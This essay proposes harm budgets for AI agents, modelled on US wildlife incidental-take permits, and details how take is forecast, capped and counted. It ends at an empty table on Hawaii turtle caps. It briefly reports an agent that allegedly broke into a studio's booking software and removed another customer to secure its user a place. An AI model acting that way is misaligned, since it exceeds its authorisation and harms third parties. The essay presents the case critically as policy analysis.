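# Harm budgets for AI agents: permits and caps for incidental side effects

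## What is incidental take, and why apply the idea to AI agents?

In US wildlife law, incidental take is harm to protected animals that results from a lawful activity but is not its purpose. A crew fishing for a common species will sometimes net an endangered one, and a ship that maps the seabed with sound may disturb whales. The law forbids both outcomes by default, but the people responsible can ask in advance for permission to cause a limited amount of such harm if they estimate it, reduce it where they can, monitor it and report what they find.

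AI agents raise a comparable problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in software or the physical world with little step-by-step supervision. While doing what its user asked, an agent may delete the wrong files, send unwanted messages or make unapproved purchases. Developers try to prevent such damage, but they may be unable to prevent all of it while keeping the agent useful. If some damage will happen anyway, operators could work under an explicit limit on it, much as a survey ship works under a limit on how many whales it may disturb. How far the comparison holds depends on what the wildlife permits allow.

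### What counts as take

The two most relevant federal statutes are the Endangered Species Act of 1973 (ESA) and the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 (MMPA). The ESA protects species that the government has listed as endangered or threatened, and the MMPA protects all marine mammals, listed or not. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service share responsibility for administering both laws, with the Fisheries Service handling whales, dolphins and most seals.

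Under the ESA, to take an animal means to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture or collect it, or to try to. The MMPA has a shorter list, covering only harassing, hunting, capturing or killing, and attempts to do so. It also splits harassment into two levels, which the National Marine Fisheries Service sets out in *Takes of Marine Mammals Incidental to Specified Activities* (2025). Level A covers acts that could injure a marine mammal, and Level B covers acts that could disturb one by disrupting behaviour such as migration, nursing or feeding. A loud noise that makes a whale stop feeding for a while may count as a take, even if it does the whale no lasting harm.

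Under federal regulations, take is incidental only if it results from a lawful activity and is not the purpose of that activity. A poacher fails both conditions. A biologist who catches a seal to tag it may be acting lawfully, but she catches it on purpose, so she needs a permit for directed take instead.

### Three routes to permission

Companies, landowners and other parties outside the federal government can apply for incidental take permits under section 10 of the ESA. Congress created these permits in 1982. The applicant submits a conservation plan that describes the expected harm, the steps to reduce and offset it, the alternatives and the funding. In *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service say section 10 covers take that is inevitable in the pursuit of some other activity,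 and use the fishing crew as an example.

Section 7 of the ESA applies to anything a federal agency authorises, funds or carries out. The agency consults one of the two wildlife services, which writes a biological opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardise a listed species or ruin its designated critical habitat. If the project is not likely to do either but some take is reasonably certain, the opinion includes an incidental take statement. The statement gives the amount or extent of take the service expects and sets binding conditions. An agency that keeps to the conditions is exempt from the ESA's general ban on take.

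The MMPA has its own procedure for US citizens engaged in a specified activity in a specified region. Commercial fishing has separate rules. If the activity could seriously injure or kill animals, the government has to issue regulations. If it will only harass them, the National Marine Fisheries Service can grant an incidental harassment authorisation for up to a year, after a period of public comment.

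Each route has its own tests:

| Test | In plain words | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | The activity takes few animals compared with the size of the population | MMPA |
| Negligible impact | The taking is not reasonably likely to hurt the species or stock through its survival or the arrival of new animals | MMPA |
| Subsistence | People who hunt the animals for subsistence can still do so | MMPA |
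| Least practicable adverse impact | The operator uses methods that cut the harm as far as cost and operations reasonably permit | MMPA |
| Minimisation and mitigation | The applicant reduces the harm and offsets what remains | ESA, section 10 |
| No jeopardy | The project is not likely to threaten the species' continued existence | ESA, section 7 |
| Reasonable and prudent measures | The agency makes minor changes that reduce the effect of the take, without redesigning the project | ESA, section 7 |

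The National Marine Fisheries Service states that the number of takes alone is not enough to support a finding of negligible impact, because the severity and timing of the disturbance also matter. The duty to use the least harmful practicable methods applies even when the expected total is tiny. A harm budget for AI agents that consisted of a single number would copy only part of this system.

Two of the routes applied to a seismic survey off Oregon and Washington. Section 7 applied because the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for the survey, and the MMPA applied because the area contained marine mammals. In February 2025 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which operates the research vessel Sally Ride, applied for permission to harass marine mammals while towing two airguns, devices that send pulses of sound into the seabed. The National Marine Fisheries Service published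 a proposal in July and took comments for 30 days. It expected the takes to stay below 1% of every population for which it had a reliable count, except killer whales, at about 2%. It signed the biological opinion on 26 August and the next day authorised 435 takes by Level B harassment and none by Level A. Of these, 33 were for species that the ESA also protects. The airguns ran from 6 to 8 September, and three independent observers on board had the power to have them switched off. The final report of 18 December, *Protected Species Mitigation and Monitoring Report* (Forest, 2025), recorded no takes and 29 sightings of a total of 256 animals, all while the ship was travelling to or from port. However, the observers did not watch at night and covered only about 15 of the 35 hours in which the airguns were active. Forest accepts that they probably missed some animals, but considers it highly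 unlikely that the true numbers reached the authorised levels for all species.

The gap between 435 and zero has at least two explanations. The agency estimated cautiously, and the observers could not see everything. An operator that reports using none of its allowance may have been careful or lucky, or may not have been looking when the harm occurred.

### The 2026 rule on "harm"

The ESA does not define "harm", the most contested word in its list of forbidden acts. The Fish and Wildlife Service first defined it by regulation in 1975. In 1981 the agency narrowed the definition to acts that actually kill or injure wildlife, expressly including significant habitat damage that does so by impairing breeding, feeding or sheltering. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld this definition as a reasonable reading of the statute. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a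 similar definition in 1999.

On 14 July 2026 the two agencies published a final rule that deleted both definitions without replacing them, effective 60 days later. They relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a law just because it is reasonable. The agencies now say that, on the best reading, modifying habitat is not take, even if it kills or injures animals. Section 10 applicants no longer have to describe the effect on habitat or explain how they will reduce it. Permits and take statements that the agencies finalised before the rule took effect remain valid, and section 7 still forbids federal projects that would destroy critical habitat.

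It is unclear how much the rule changes in practice. The law firm Troutman, in *Rescission of the Harm Definition* (2026), notes that the Fish and Wildlife Service still has a regulatory definition of "harass", which may be broad enough to cover some of what the rescinded definition covered. In the rule, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service adopt Justice Scalia's view, from his dissent in *Sweet Home*, that "harm" requires an act directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal. That view is hard to reconcile with a permit system for unintended harm, although the same document treats the accidental catch of an endangered fish as a proper case for a permit. Conservation groups sued on the day of publication. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, argues in *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration*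 (2026) that the statute's wording prohibits harming species by destroying their habitat. Fortozo, in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (2026), reports that the Justice Department was defending the rule in October 2026.

The dispute matters for any limit on AI agents. If a landowner fells the trees in which a protected owl breeds, the effect on the owl is the same before and after the rule, but the number of takes counted may fall from one to zero. Agents can also do indirect damage. For example, an agent that fills a team's shared documents with unreliable entries makes everyone's work harder, even if no files are lost. Whoever defines harm decides whether this counts against the agent's budget.

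### Side effects of AI agents

In *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), the US advocacy group ARI distinguishes agents from earlier AI by their ability to pursue specific objectives autonomously. Older systems mostly produced predictions, text or images, and a person decided what to do with them. An agent can order groceries or negotiate a contract itself, so its mistakes can affect other people before anyone has reviewed them.

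Side-effect harm is damage that an agent causes while doing a legitimate task that neither required nor authorised it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) has a minor example from Australia. A man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking software and removed someone else to make room for him.

Three other kinds of trouble can look similar. The first is misuse, in which the user wants the damage, as when someone directs an agent to break into a rival's accounts. This is the equivalent of poaching, and a budget for accidents should not cover it. The second is plain failure. If the agent had reported that the class was full and given up, the user would have been disappointed but nobody else would have lost anything. The third is harm that the user asked for in the course of legitimate work. Someone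 who tells an agent to delete a folder has authorised the loss of its contents, so that loss is not a side effect, even if the user later regrets it. The line is less clear when the user says only "free up some space" and the agent deletes the family photographs. Whether that was authorised depends on what the instruction reasonably meant, and a count of side effects will depend on many such judgements.

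The fitness class differs from the seismic survey because bumping the other customer was how the agent got its user the place, whereas disturbing whales does not help the survey. Both are unauthorised harms in the course of a lawful task, but incidental take fits harm that is a by-product of the task much better than harm used as a shortcut to complete it. An allowance that covered shortcuts could amount to a licence to break rules a certain number of times a month.

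A harm budget is an explicit limit on the total side-effect harm that an agent, a fleet or an operator may cause in a period. A fleet here means all the agents one operator runs, or all the running copies of one model. No budget would allow catastrophic harm, just as section 7 has no allowance for a project likely to jeopardise a species.

### Why a limit above zero, and a limit on what?

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent causes a harmful side effect in one of every 10,000 tasks, which would be a good record for many human assistants. A fleet of these agents completing a million tasks a month would cause about 100 harms a month. If no harms were allowed, the operator would have to shut the fleet down or restrict it to tasks in which nothing can go wrong. If the work is valuable, operators will routinely break that rule, and people who expect to break a rule have little reason to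 keep careful records of the violations. A permit that allows a limited number of harms would at least make record-keeping a condition of operating.

For now, the law deals with harm from agents mainly after it happens. Axios reports that suing under existing law is one of the main ways to get redress, and a central dispute is whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. A harm budget would require an estimate of the harm and a limit on it before the agents start.

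One objection is that permission breeds complacency. Another is that harm from software is easier to prevent than harm at sea. An operator can keep backups, delay payments or require a person to approve a deletion, so zero may be attainable for some kinds of damage. The wildlife system can address both objections. The Sally Ride was allowed 435 takes by disturbance and none by injury, and it still had to reduce disturbance as far as practicable. An agent's permit could likewise allow a few unwanted emails but no unrecoverable loss of data.

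The first serious difficulty is that agent harm has no natural unit to count, as wildlife take has in the individual animal. The incident at the fitness class could count as one harm (a customer lost her place) or two (the studio also suffered a break-in), and a single faulty command that deletes 10,000 files could count as one harm or 10,000. When wildlife regulators cannot put a number on the animals, Section 7 allows them to state the extent of the take in some other way, and the opinion on the seismic survey tied its take estimates to the length of the ship's track and the number of survey days. A similar approach might work for agents, with a limit on tasks or on permissions to delete and spend, though it would restrict [exposure](#) to harm without counting the harm itself.

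Animals also belong to populations of known or estimated size, so regulators can use "small numbers" and "negligible impact" as tests. The survey's permit allowed 156 takes of short-beaked common dolphins, from a population of more than a million. The same number of blue whale takes would have equaled about 8% of a population of 1,898. Nobody has a comparable total for deleted files or unwanted purchases, and the people harmed are not interchangeable members of a population.

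## How do wildlife regulators decide how much take to allow?

The 435 takes on the Sally Ride's permit were a forecast, based on an estimate of how many animals would be near enough to the airguns for the noise to disturb them. The number didn't depend on how much disturbance those populations could withstand, which wildlife agencies judge separately, with different data and often under a different legal test. In most permits, the agency sets the number from the forecast and uses the separate judgment to determine whether it may issue the permit.

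### Forecasting take at sea

A larger survey from 2026 shows the arithmetic in full. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a research institute of Columbia University, planned to tow 36 airguns behind its ship, the Marcus G. Langseth, through deep water some 600 km off South Carolina. The guns were to fire on 20 days between July and September. The forecast for each species is a product:

takes = animals per km² × km² exposed to harmful sound per day × days

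Regulators have to define which sounds are harmful before anyone can measure the area. The National Marine Fisheries Service generally assumes that pulsed sound, such as an airgun's, disturbs a marine mammal at 160 decibels or more, and that continuous sound, such as drilling, does so at 120. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, these levels correspond to underwater pressures of 100 pascals and 1 pascal. A whale exposed to pulsed sound at 161 decibels therefore counts as taken, while one exposed at 159 does not. The agency accepts that an animal's reaction also depends on its hearing, its stage of life and its distance from the source, but it uses a single threshold for each type of sound because operators can predict and measure it for most activities.

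According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *L-DEO IHA Application for the western Central Atlantic Ocean* (2025), airgun noise reaches 160 decibels or more out to 6,733 metres from the airguns. A ship moving at 4.1 knots covers about 182 km in a day, so it exposes a band about 13.5 km wide, or roughly 2,593 km² of sea, to that noise. At 5 knots, the daily area is 3,132 km². The plan had four days at the lower speed and 16 at the higher one, plus 25% for delays, for a total of 75,604 km².

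The Observatory took its densities from a model of marine mammals in the North Atlantic. The model's estimate for the survey area is 0.003625 sperm whales per square kilometre, or about one per 276 km². Multiplying that density by 75,604 gives 274. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Incidental Harassment Authorization* (2026), issued on 16 June, allows 274 takes of sperm whales, all by disturbance.

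The agency sometimes adjusts the product. For killer whales, the formula gave two, but they travel in groups, so the agency raised the figure to four, the average group size. The agency calculates injuries separately, using higher thresholds, so that calculation covers a much smaller area of sea. For minke whales, it added two possible injuries to 57 disturbances.

Several of the assumptions push the forecast up. The density figures assume no survey is under way, although some animals probably swim away before the noise reaches the threshold. When researchers measured airgun pulses in the Gulf of Mexico, almost all were quieter than the Observatory's sound model had predicted. The method also adds up the daily totals without correcting for whales the ship meets more than once, so 274 takes could mean fewer than 274 whales.

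### Forecasting eagle deaths at wind farms

Bald and golden eagles have a statute of their own, the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, and a wind farm that expects to kill some can apply to the Fish and Wildlife Service for a permit. The Service forecasts the deaths with a collision risk model, which is again a product of three terms:

deaths per year = exposure × collision probability × operating time and airspace

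Exposure is the amount of eagle flight at the site, which surveyors measure before construction in eagle-minutes. REWI's *What Do We Know about Impacts & Risk Factors to Wildlife and Habitat?* describes these as minutes of flight within a certain range of heights. Collision probability is the chance that an eagle-minute near a running turbine ends in a death. The last term scales the result to account for the number of turbines, the space around their blades and the daylight hours in which they turn.

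Nobody knows exposure or collision probability exactly, especially for a wind farm that hasn't been built. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service therefore starts with a prior for each, a probability distribution based on data from other sites, and updates it with data from the site in question. For a permit at the Goodnoe Hills wind farm, the Service's *Bayesian Eagle Collision Risk Model* used an exposure prior that averages about 0.35 eagle-minutes per unit of survey effort. The prior for collision probability averages about 0.6%, or roughly one death per 170 eagle-minutes.

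At an invented site with the same priors, surveyors put in 100 units of effort and record 10 eagle-minutes. Those data alone give an exposure of 0.100, and the prior raises it slightly, to 0.107. At a second site, they put in five units and see no eagles. The estimate there is about 0.125, higher than at the site where they did see eagles, because five units of effort are too few to outweigh the prior. A developer therefore cannot get a low forecast simply by not looking. If the turbines at the first site have the equivalent of 2,000 units of operating time and airspace in a year, the forecast is about 1.2 eagle deaths annually.

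That figure is an average over a wide spread of possible death rates. In the invented example, there is about a one in five chance that the true rate is above 1.9 a year. That makes 1.9 the 80th quantile, the value with 80% of the spread below it. For years the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service wrote the 80th quantile into permits for both golden and bald eagles. *Updated Collision Risk Model Priors for Estimating Eagle Fatalities at Wind Energy Facilities* (2021) kept it for golden eagles but lowered it to the 60th for bald eagles, whose numbers are growing. At the invented site, this would cut the permitted figure for bald eagles from about 1.9 a year to about 1.2.

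The Service limits take in each eagle management unit, a large region, and also checks how permits affect the local population. A high forecast for one wind farm lets the company kill more eagles before it breaches its permit, but the forecast is cautious because it reduces the take the Service can permit elsewhere. If the forecast is too low, the Service may permit more deaths than the region's eagle population can sustain. An overestimate is easier to correct, because the Service can replace the initial figure with a more precise one when the wind farm has data on actual deaths.

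Wind companies objected that the 80th quantile made them pay more for deaths that were unlikely to happen, and a major trade association preferred the 50th or 60th for bald eagles. Many state wildlife agencies wanted a panel of experts to refine the bald eagle figures first. The Service replied that the 60th quantile balanced the bald eagle's more secure status against the uncertainty of the estimates, and that monitoring at permitted wind farms was the best source of better data. Other commenters objected to the model itself, some saying it predicted too many deaths and others too few. The Service declined to reconsider the model because it had already been through three peer reviews and three rounds of public comment.

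In 2024 the Service added general permits, which do not include a predicted number of deaths for each site. A wind farm in an area with few eagles, and far enough from known nests, can register, pay standard fees and accept standard conditions. The Service tracks deaths across the programme instead of modelling them at each of these wind farms. It checks permit holders' reports to see whether they are keeping to the terms (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024). A wind farm that does not qualify still needs a specific permit with its own estimate. General permits are quicker for everyone, but they depend on low-risk sites being easy to recognise from a map.

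### How much can a population bear?

For marine mammals, US law has a formula that answers the second question, at least for deaths. It gives the potential biological removal, or PBR, of a stock, which is roughly a group of one species that shares an area and interbreeds. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Draft 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2025) repeats the statutory definition: the maximum number of animals, leaving out natural deaths, that people may remove while the stock can still reach or maintain its optimum sustainable population. The formula is

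PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a deliberately low estimate of the number of animals in the stock. Rmax is the stock's maximum yearly growth rate, which it would reach if it were small and had plenty of food. The agency usually assumes 4% for whales and dolphins. The formula halves this rate because growth slows as a stock approaches its natural size. Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, normally 0.1 for endangered stocks and 0.5 for stocks that are threatened, depleted or of unknown status. A lower factor reserves more of the growth for recovery and leaves more room for error in the other two terms.

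A stock with an Nmin of 5,000, the usual growth rate and a recovery factor of 0.5 has a PBR of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 50 animals a year. If the stock were endangered, the PBR would be 10. Regulators use a low Nmin for the same reason they use a high quantile for eagles, which is that when they are unsure, they assume fewer animals and more harm.

PBR can be less than one animal a year, as it is for the North Atlantic right whale. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* puts the population at 384 at the start of 2024, with a range of 375 to 394. With 375 as Nmin and the usual values for an endangered whale, PBR is 0.75, or three whales every four years. The decline of 2015 to 2020 appears to have slowed, but yearly deaths are still above the thresholds for recovery, according to the same paper.

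PBR has its main legal force in commercial fishing. A stock that loses more animals to people than its PBR becomes a "strategic" stock, and if certain fisheries are killing its members, the Fisheries Service has to draw up a plan to bring those deaths below PBR. For a seismic survey, the agency lists PBR only as a rough indicator of how the stock is doing. Four stocks from the Langseth survey show what this means in practice:

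| Stock | Nmin | PBR per year | Deaths and serious injuries caused by people, per year | Takes authorised for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue whale | 402 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sperm whale | 4,639 | 9.28 | 0.2 | 274 |
| Minke whale | 17,002 | 170 | 9.4 | 59 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 14,292 | 143 | 218 | 936 (includes long-finned pilot whales) |

The authorised takes exceed PBR in three of the four rows without breaking any rule, because PBR limits deaths and serious injuries, while the survey's permit covers only harassment. The pilot whales are a harder case because people were already killing more of them each year than the stock's PBR, and the agency still allowed up to 936 disturbances on top. It could do so because the legal test for the survey was negligible impact, which requires the agency to judge how much the disturbance affects survival and breeding, and the statute has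 no formula for converting disturbances into deaths.

No single limit applies to every permit. Regulators hold eagle permits to regional limits and fisheries to potential biological removal (PBR). A section 7 project must not jeopardise the species, and that test has no numerical threshold.

### When something else can stand in for a number

Both calculations assume that someone can estimate the number of animals. Congress knew this would not always be possible. When it created incidental take statements in 1982, a committee report said they should contain a number "where possible", and gave fish eggs sucked into a power plant's cooling system as an example of something nobody could be expected to count. In such cases the agencies set the limit using a surrogate, such as an area of habitat.

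The leading case on the limits of regulators' discretion is *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen*. In 2001 two federal agencies wanted to hold about 75 timber sales in Oregon's forests. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the logging would not jeopardise the northern spotted owl, and its take statement covered "all spotted owls" affected by clearing or degrading 22,227 acres of habitat. Conservation groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck the statement down in an opinion by Tashima (2007).

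The court found three faults with the statement. It covered more logging than anyone had approved, because the Service had since withdrawn its opinion for part of the land. It also gave no number and no good reason for leaving one out. The Service said its owl surveys were out of date, but it never said that it could not do new ones. The third fault, which matters most for the design of limits, was that the limit could not work as a trigger. Agencies have to consult again when a project reaches its take limit, but this project could not reach a limit of "all" the owls on the logged land until the last tree was down, even if the loggers killed far more owls than the Service expected.

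Tashima wrote that the Service could use habitat as a surrogate as long as the limit could still act as a trigger. He also drew on an earlier case about cattle grazing, in which the Service had said that take of a small fish would be excessive if "ecological conditions" did not improve. The court had rejected that limit because neither the ranchers nor the government could tell whether they were meeting it.

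In *Interagency Cooperation* (2015), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service turned these rulings into a regulation with three conditions for using a surrogate. The agencies must describe the causal link between the surrogate and the take, explain why it is impractical to count or monitor individual animals, and set a clear standard for when the project has exceeded the limit. In their example, a road crossing will fill three seasonal pools, a quarter of an acre in all, where a threatened fairy shrimp lives. The pools are easy to count, but a single pool may hold thousands of shrimp, as well as their eggs.

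The surrogate in this example has the same scope as the project, which is what the court objected to in *Allen*, the owl case. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service argue that such a surrogate can still trigger a new consultation if someone monitors the project during the work. Here, consultation starts again if the builders discover a fourth pool or fill more than a quarter of an acre.

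This answer is only partly convincing. A project that grows beyond its plan would exceed the limit on pools, but one that stays within its plan could do more damage than expected without exceeding it, for instance if the three pools held ten times as many shrimp as usual. This may be acceptable for shrimp, since filling a pool kills everything in it and the agencies assumed as much from the start. It would not be acceptable for owls, because the Service did not know how many owls would be harmed per acre. A surrogate is safest when the harm per unit is either well known or already assumed to be total.

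Officials have since tried to make the standard concrete. A drafting template from NOAA, the parent agency of the Fisheries Service, suggests wording under which a project exceeds its take if outages happen more often, last longer or come at different times than the biological opinion described. An engineer could check this from a log, without observing any fish. Courts have not always required a number. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. BLM* (2012), opponents of a pipeline objected that the take statement set no limit on the eggs and fry of a threatened trout. The Ninth Circuit set aside the government's biological opinion, but on two other grounds.

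### Where the estimates are weak

A take forecast based on animal density can be no more accurate than the density estimate. For the pantropical spotted dolphin, the Langseth notice gives two abundance figures: 2,757 animals in the official stock assessment and 321,740 in the model used to estimate take. The permit allows 2,303 takes, which is 0.7% of the larger figure and 84% of the smaller. The larger figure is the more sensible comparison because the model covers a different area, extending far out into the Atlantic, where the survey was to take place, but it may still be inaccurate. Data are poor for other species as well. According to the same notice, surveys recorded one sighting of rough-toothed dolphins in 2011 and none in 2016.

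The National Marine Fisheries Service replies that the model is the best scientific information available and draws on more than 35 years of surveys. The statute requires only the best available information, so an operator with poor data can still get a permit, and its take limit will look as exact as one based on good data.

Official assessments are also slow to change. The Marine Mammal Commission (2025), an independent federal body that reviews marine mammal policy, noted that the National Marine Fisheries Service had revised only 11 of its 116 Atlantic stock reports for 2024, four of which had new information on abundance. The drafts generally covered 2018 to 2022, and the Fisheries Service's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2026) did not appear until April 2026. The agency attributes some of the delay to peer review. The law requires it to review strategic stocks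 every year and others at least every three years, but it has to revise a report only if the review shows that the stock's status has changed or can be described more accurately.

Harm also adds up across permits. If ten surveys each disturb 1% of a population, their combined impact may be significant even if each survey's impact is negligible. For the Langseth survey's permit, the Fisheries Service assessed one ship's activity. The agency usually replies that it accounts for other activities through the baseline, since a stock's current size and trend already reflect their past effects. This argument has some merit, but it depends on up-to-date stock assessments and can hide long-standing harm. The agency remarks in its notice for the survey that large ships are now so common in every ocean that people usually treat their noise as part of the background.

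Regulators can do better when they assess many projects at once. In 2021 the Fisheries Service issued a five-year rule for oil and gas surveys in the Gulf of Mexico, after finding that their total take would have a negligible impact. Individual companies then apply for letters of authorisation under that shared assessment, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) gave notice of letters for bp, Viridien and LLOG, among others. The regional limits for eagles work in a similar way, and under PBR regulators compare deaths from all human causes with a single figure. Each of these arrangements needs somebody to keep a shared tally, and each is limited in scope. The Gulf rule, for example, covers only one industry in one sea.

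Finally, applicants supply many of the numbers. The Observatory estimated its own takes using its own sound model, and the National Marine Fisheries Service says it based its proposed numbers on those estimates. An applicant has a reason to keep the forecast low enough to count as "small numbers", but also a reason to keep it high, since a larger allowance is harder to exceed.

The agency protects itself mainly by controlling the method. It sets the sound thresholds, the density data are public, and outsiders can comment before it decides. An applicant's figures can change before the permit is issued. In its application, the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory listed 201 takes of pygmy and dwarf sperm whales, all as disturbance, based on an injury zone that reached less than a metre from the airguns. A second test for injury, based on the peak pressure of each pulse, puts the zone for these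 species at 268 metres. The final permit keeps the total at 201 but lists eight of the takes as possible injuries.

For eagles, the Fish and Wildlife Service now calculates the expected deaths itself. Under the current guidance, as Kritz (2021) describes it, developers no longer have to predict deaths and only have to submit their data on how eagles use the site. This stops a developer from choosing a model because it predicts few deaths. However, the developer still runs the surveys, and if they take place mainly in months when few eagles are present, the Service's model will produce a low forecast.

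## How is take counted, and what happens at the limit?

Nobody sees every whale that an airgun disturbs or every eagle that a turbine kills, so regulators have to work from a partial count and an estimate of how many animals went uncounted. If either is poor, an operator can exceed its take limit without anyone noticing.

### Watching from ships and boats

On a seismic survey, observers stand on a high deck with binoculars and record the species, number, distance and behaviour of the animals they see, and whether the airguns were firing. They also try to prevent harm. In a typical US survey, they watch the water for about half an hour before the crew starts the guns. The crew begins with a single small gun and adds the rest gradually, which gives animals time to leave. If a whale then enters the shutdown zone, commonly the area within 500 metres of the guns, the observers have the crew switch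 off the guns.

A shutdown zone of that size can prevent injuries but does little to prevent disturbance. The Langseth's airguns could disturb a whale almost 7 km away, and at that distance an observer will miss many animals even in good weather. Some ships also tow underwater microphones, which pick up clicks and calls at night and in fog. But they cannot detect a silent whale, and it is hard to tell from the sounds how many animals are present.

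Counting is easier on a fishing boat because the crew hauls the animal to the side of the boat. Hawaii's shallow-set longline boats catch swordfish on long lines of baited hooks near the surface, and sometimes hook or entangle a sea turtle. Regulators call each event an interaction, whether or not the turtle survives. The National Marine Fisheries Service puts an observer on every shallow-set trip and instructs the observer to report each turtle by satellite phone.

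Most fisheries have far less coverage. For 2026, NOAA Fisheries (2025) set observer coverage at 7% in Hawaii's deep-set longline fishery, which mainly catches tuna. At that rate, each turtle an observer records stands for about 14 caught by the fleet. If turtles were caught at random across trips and the fleet caught 40, there would be a 5.5% chance that observers saw none. The agency wants to replace some observers with cameras that film the catch for reviewers on shore. Cameras could cover every trip at lower cost, but a reviewer may miss a turtle that comes off the hook before it reaches the camera's view.

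### Correcting for carcasses nobody finds

At wind farms, searchers walk set routes under the turbines every few days or weeks and look for dead birds and bats. They miss some because the carcasses land where nobody searches, scavengers take them before the search, or the searchers walk past them. In *Estimating wind turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015) combine these three factors into a single detection probability, g.

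Biologists measure each of these separately. They map the area where carcasses are likely to fall and work out how much of it the searchers cover. They leave carcasses on the ground and check how long they last. Finally, they hide others and see how many the searchers find. In the simplest case, detection probability is the product of the results:

g = share landing in the searched area × share still there at the search × share the searcher finds

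Suppose that 75% of carcasses land in the searched area, half of those last until the next search, and searchers find 80% of what is left. Then g is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.3. If the searchers find three carcasses, the best simple estimate is 3 ÷ 0.3, or ten deaths. Real calculations are more complicated because a searcher who misses a carcass on one visit may find it on the next, when it is usually harder to see.

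When searchers find no carcasses, dividing the count by g, the detection probability, gives an estimate of zero deaths even if animals died. With a g of 0.3, each dead animal has a 70% chance of going unfound, so the chance of missing all of them is 0.7ⁿ for n deaths. For eight deaths, this is about 5.8%. If a permit allows five deaths and the turbines kill six, the searchers still have about a 12% chance of finding no carcasses.

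The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, developed a method for this problem called Evidence of Absence. Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of Absence software*, describe a program that takes the search results and the detection probability and calculates the largest number of deaths that is still credible. It uses Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible total by how well it explains the carcass count. The table gives the answers when searchers find nothing, on the simplifying assumption that all totals were equally likely before the search:

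| Detection probability | Upper limit on deaths, with at least 95% certainty | Upper limit on deaths, with at least 50% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 98 | 22 |

The bottom row is more realistic than it looks. USGS's *Some Approaches to Accounting for Incidental Carcass Discoveries in Non-Monitored Years* uses the example of a permit with a detection probability of 0.15 in the first year and no formal searches in the next four. When detection varies from year to year, Huso and colleagues use a weighted average. If the same number of animals die each year, the average here is 0.15 ÷ 5, or 0.03. Maintenance crews may find carcasses in the years without searches, but nobody knows how likely they are to notice one. That makes it hard to estimate total deaths from what they find, though ignoring those carcasses would discard evidence of deaths.

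The choice of column affects the count as much as the quality of the search does. For the operator in the second row, a regulator that requires 95% certainty would count eight deaths, and one that requires 50% would count one. The operator gains more from better searches under the stricter rule, where they can preserve a large part of its allowance. The same calculation would apply to an operator that audits only a sample of its AI agents' logs.

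*Evidence of absence (v2.0) software user guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017) added tools for comparing designs of long-term take permits before anyone issues them. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service offers training in the method. The method's main weakness is that its answer depends on the field trials. If searchers work harder during a trial than on an ordinary day, the measured detection probability (g) will be too high and the credible number of deaths too low.

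### Hard caps and review triggers

A hard cap stops the activity when the count reaches the limit, while a review trigger only requires a new assessment. Take statements under section 7 of the ESA are review triggers by default. The National Marine Fisheries Service says that the law does not necessarily require it to close a fishery that exceeds the limit in its take statement, and that it imposes a hard cap only where it finds one necessary or appropriate. Continuing past the limit is still risky, because the exemption from the ban on take covers only the take in the statement.

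Many permits provide for smaller steps before either point. Under adaptive management, the permit sets out what the operator will change if harm accumulates faster than forecast. For example, a wind company that is killing too many bats may have to keep its turbines still on nights with little wind, when bats fly most. General permits for eagles work similarly, though they have no site-by-site forecast. A company that finds three dead eagles of one species at a wind farm during the permit's term must notify the Fish and Wildlife Service and take further measures. If it finds a fourth, it can operate until the permit expires but cannot renew it. These thresholds are based on carcasses found, with no correction for those missed, so a company that searches badly is less likely to reach them.

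The government also has a "No Surprises" policy, under which a landowner who follows an approved conservation plan generally does not have to provide more land or money if circumstances change in unforeseen ways. This gives landowners more reason to apply for permits, but it leaves the public with much of the risk that the original estimate was wrong.

Operators usually have to provide mitigation even if they never reach their limit. Wind companies that expect to kill golden eagles often pay to make power poles elsewhere safer, so that fewer eagles are electrocuted. The agencies can suspend or revoke a permit if the operator breaks its terms, and a knowing violation of the ESA can bring a fine of up to $50,000 and up to a year in prison. Operating without a permit can cost much more. In April 2022 ESI Energy, a wind company owned by NextEra, pleaded guilty to killing eagles in Wyoming and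 New Mexico and agreed to pay more than $8 million in fines and restitution. It acknowledged at least 150 eagle deaths at its wind farms since 2012, and it had not applied for the permits that could have covered them.

### Turtle limits in Hawaii's swordfish fishery

Hawaii's shallow-set fishery has used both kinds of limit, sometimes for different turtles at the same time. A court order closed the fishery in the early 2000s because of its effect on turtles. It reopened in 2004 with large circle hooks, mackerel-type bait and a hard cap for each of two species. The caps applied to interactions, so even a turtle that swam away counted toward them.

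| Date | Leatherback cap | Loggerhead cap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
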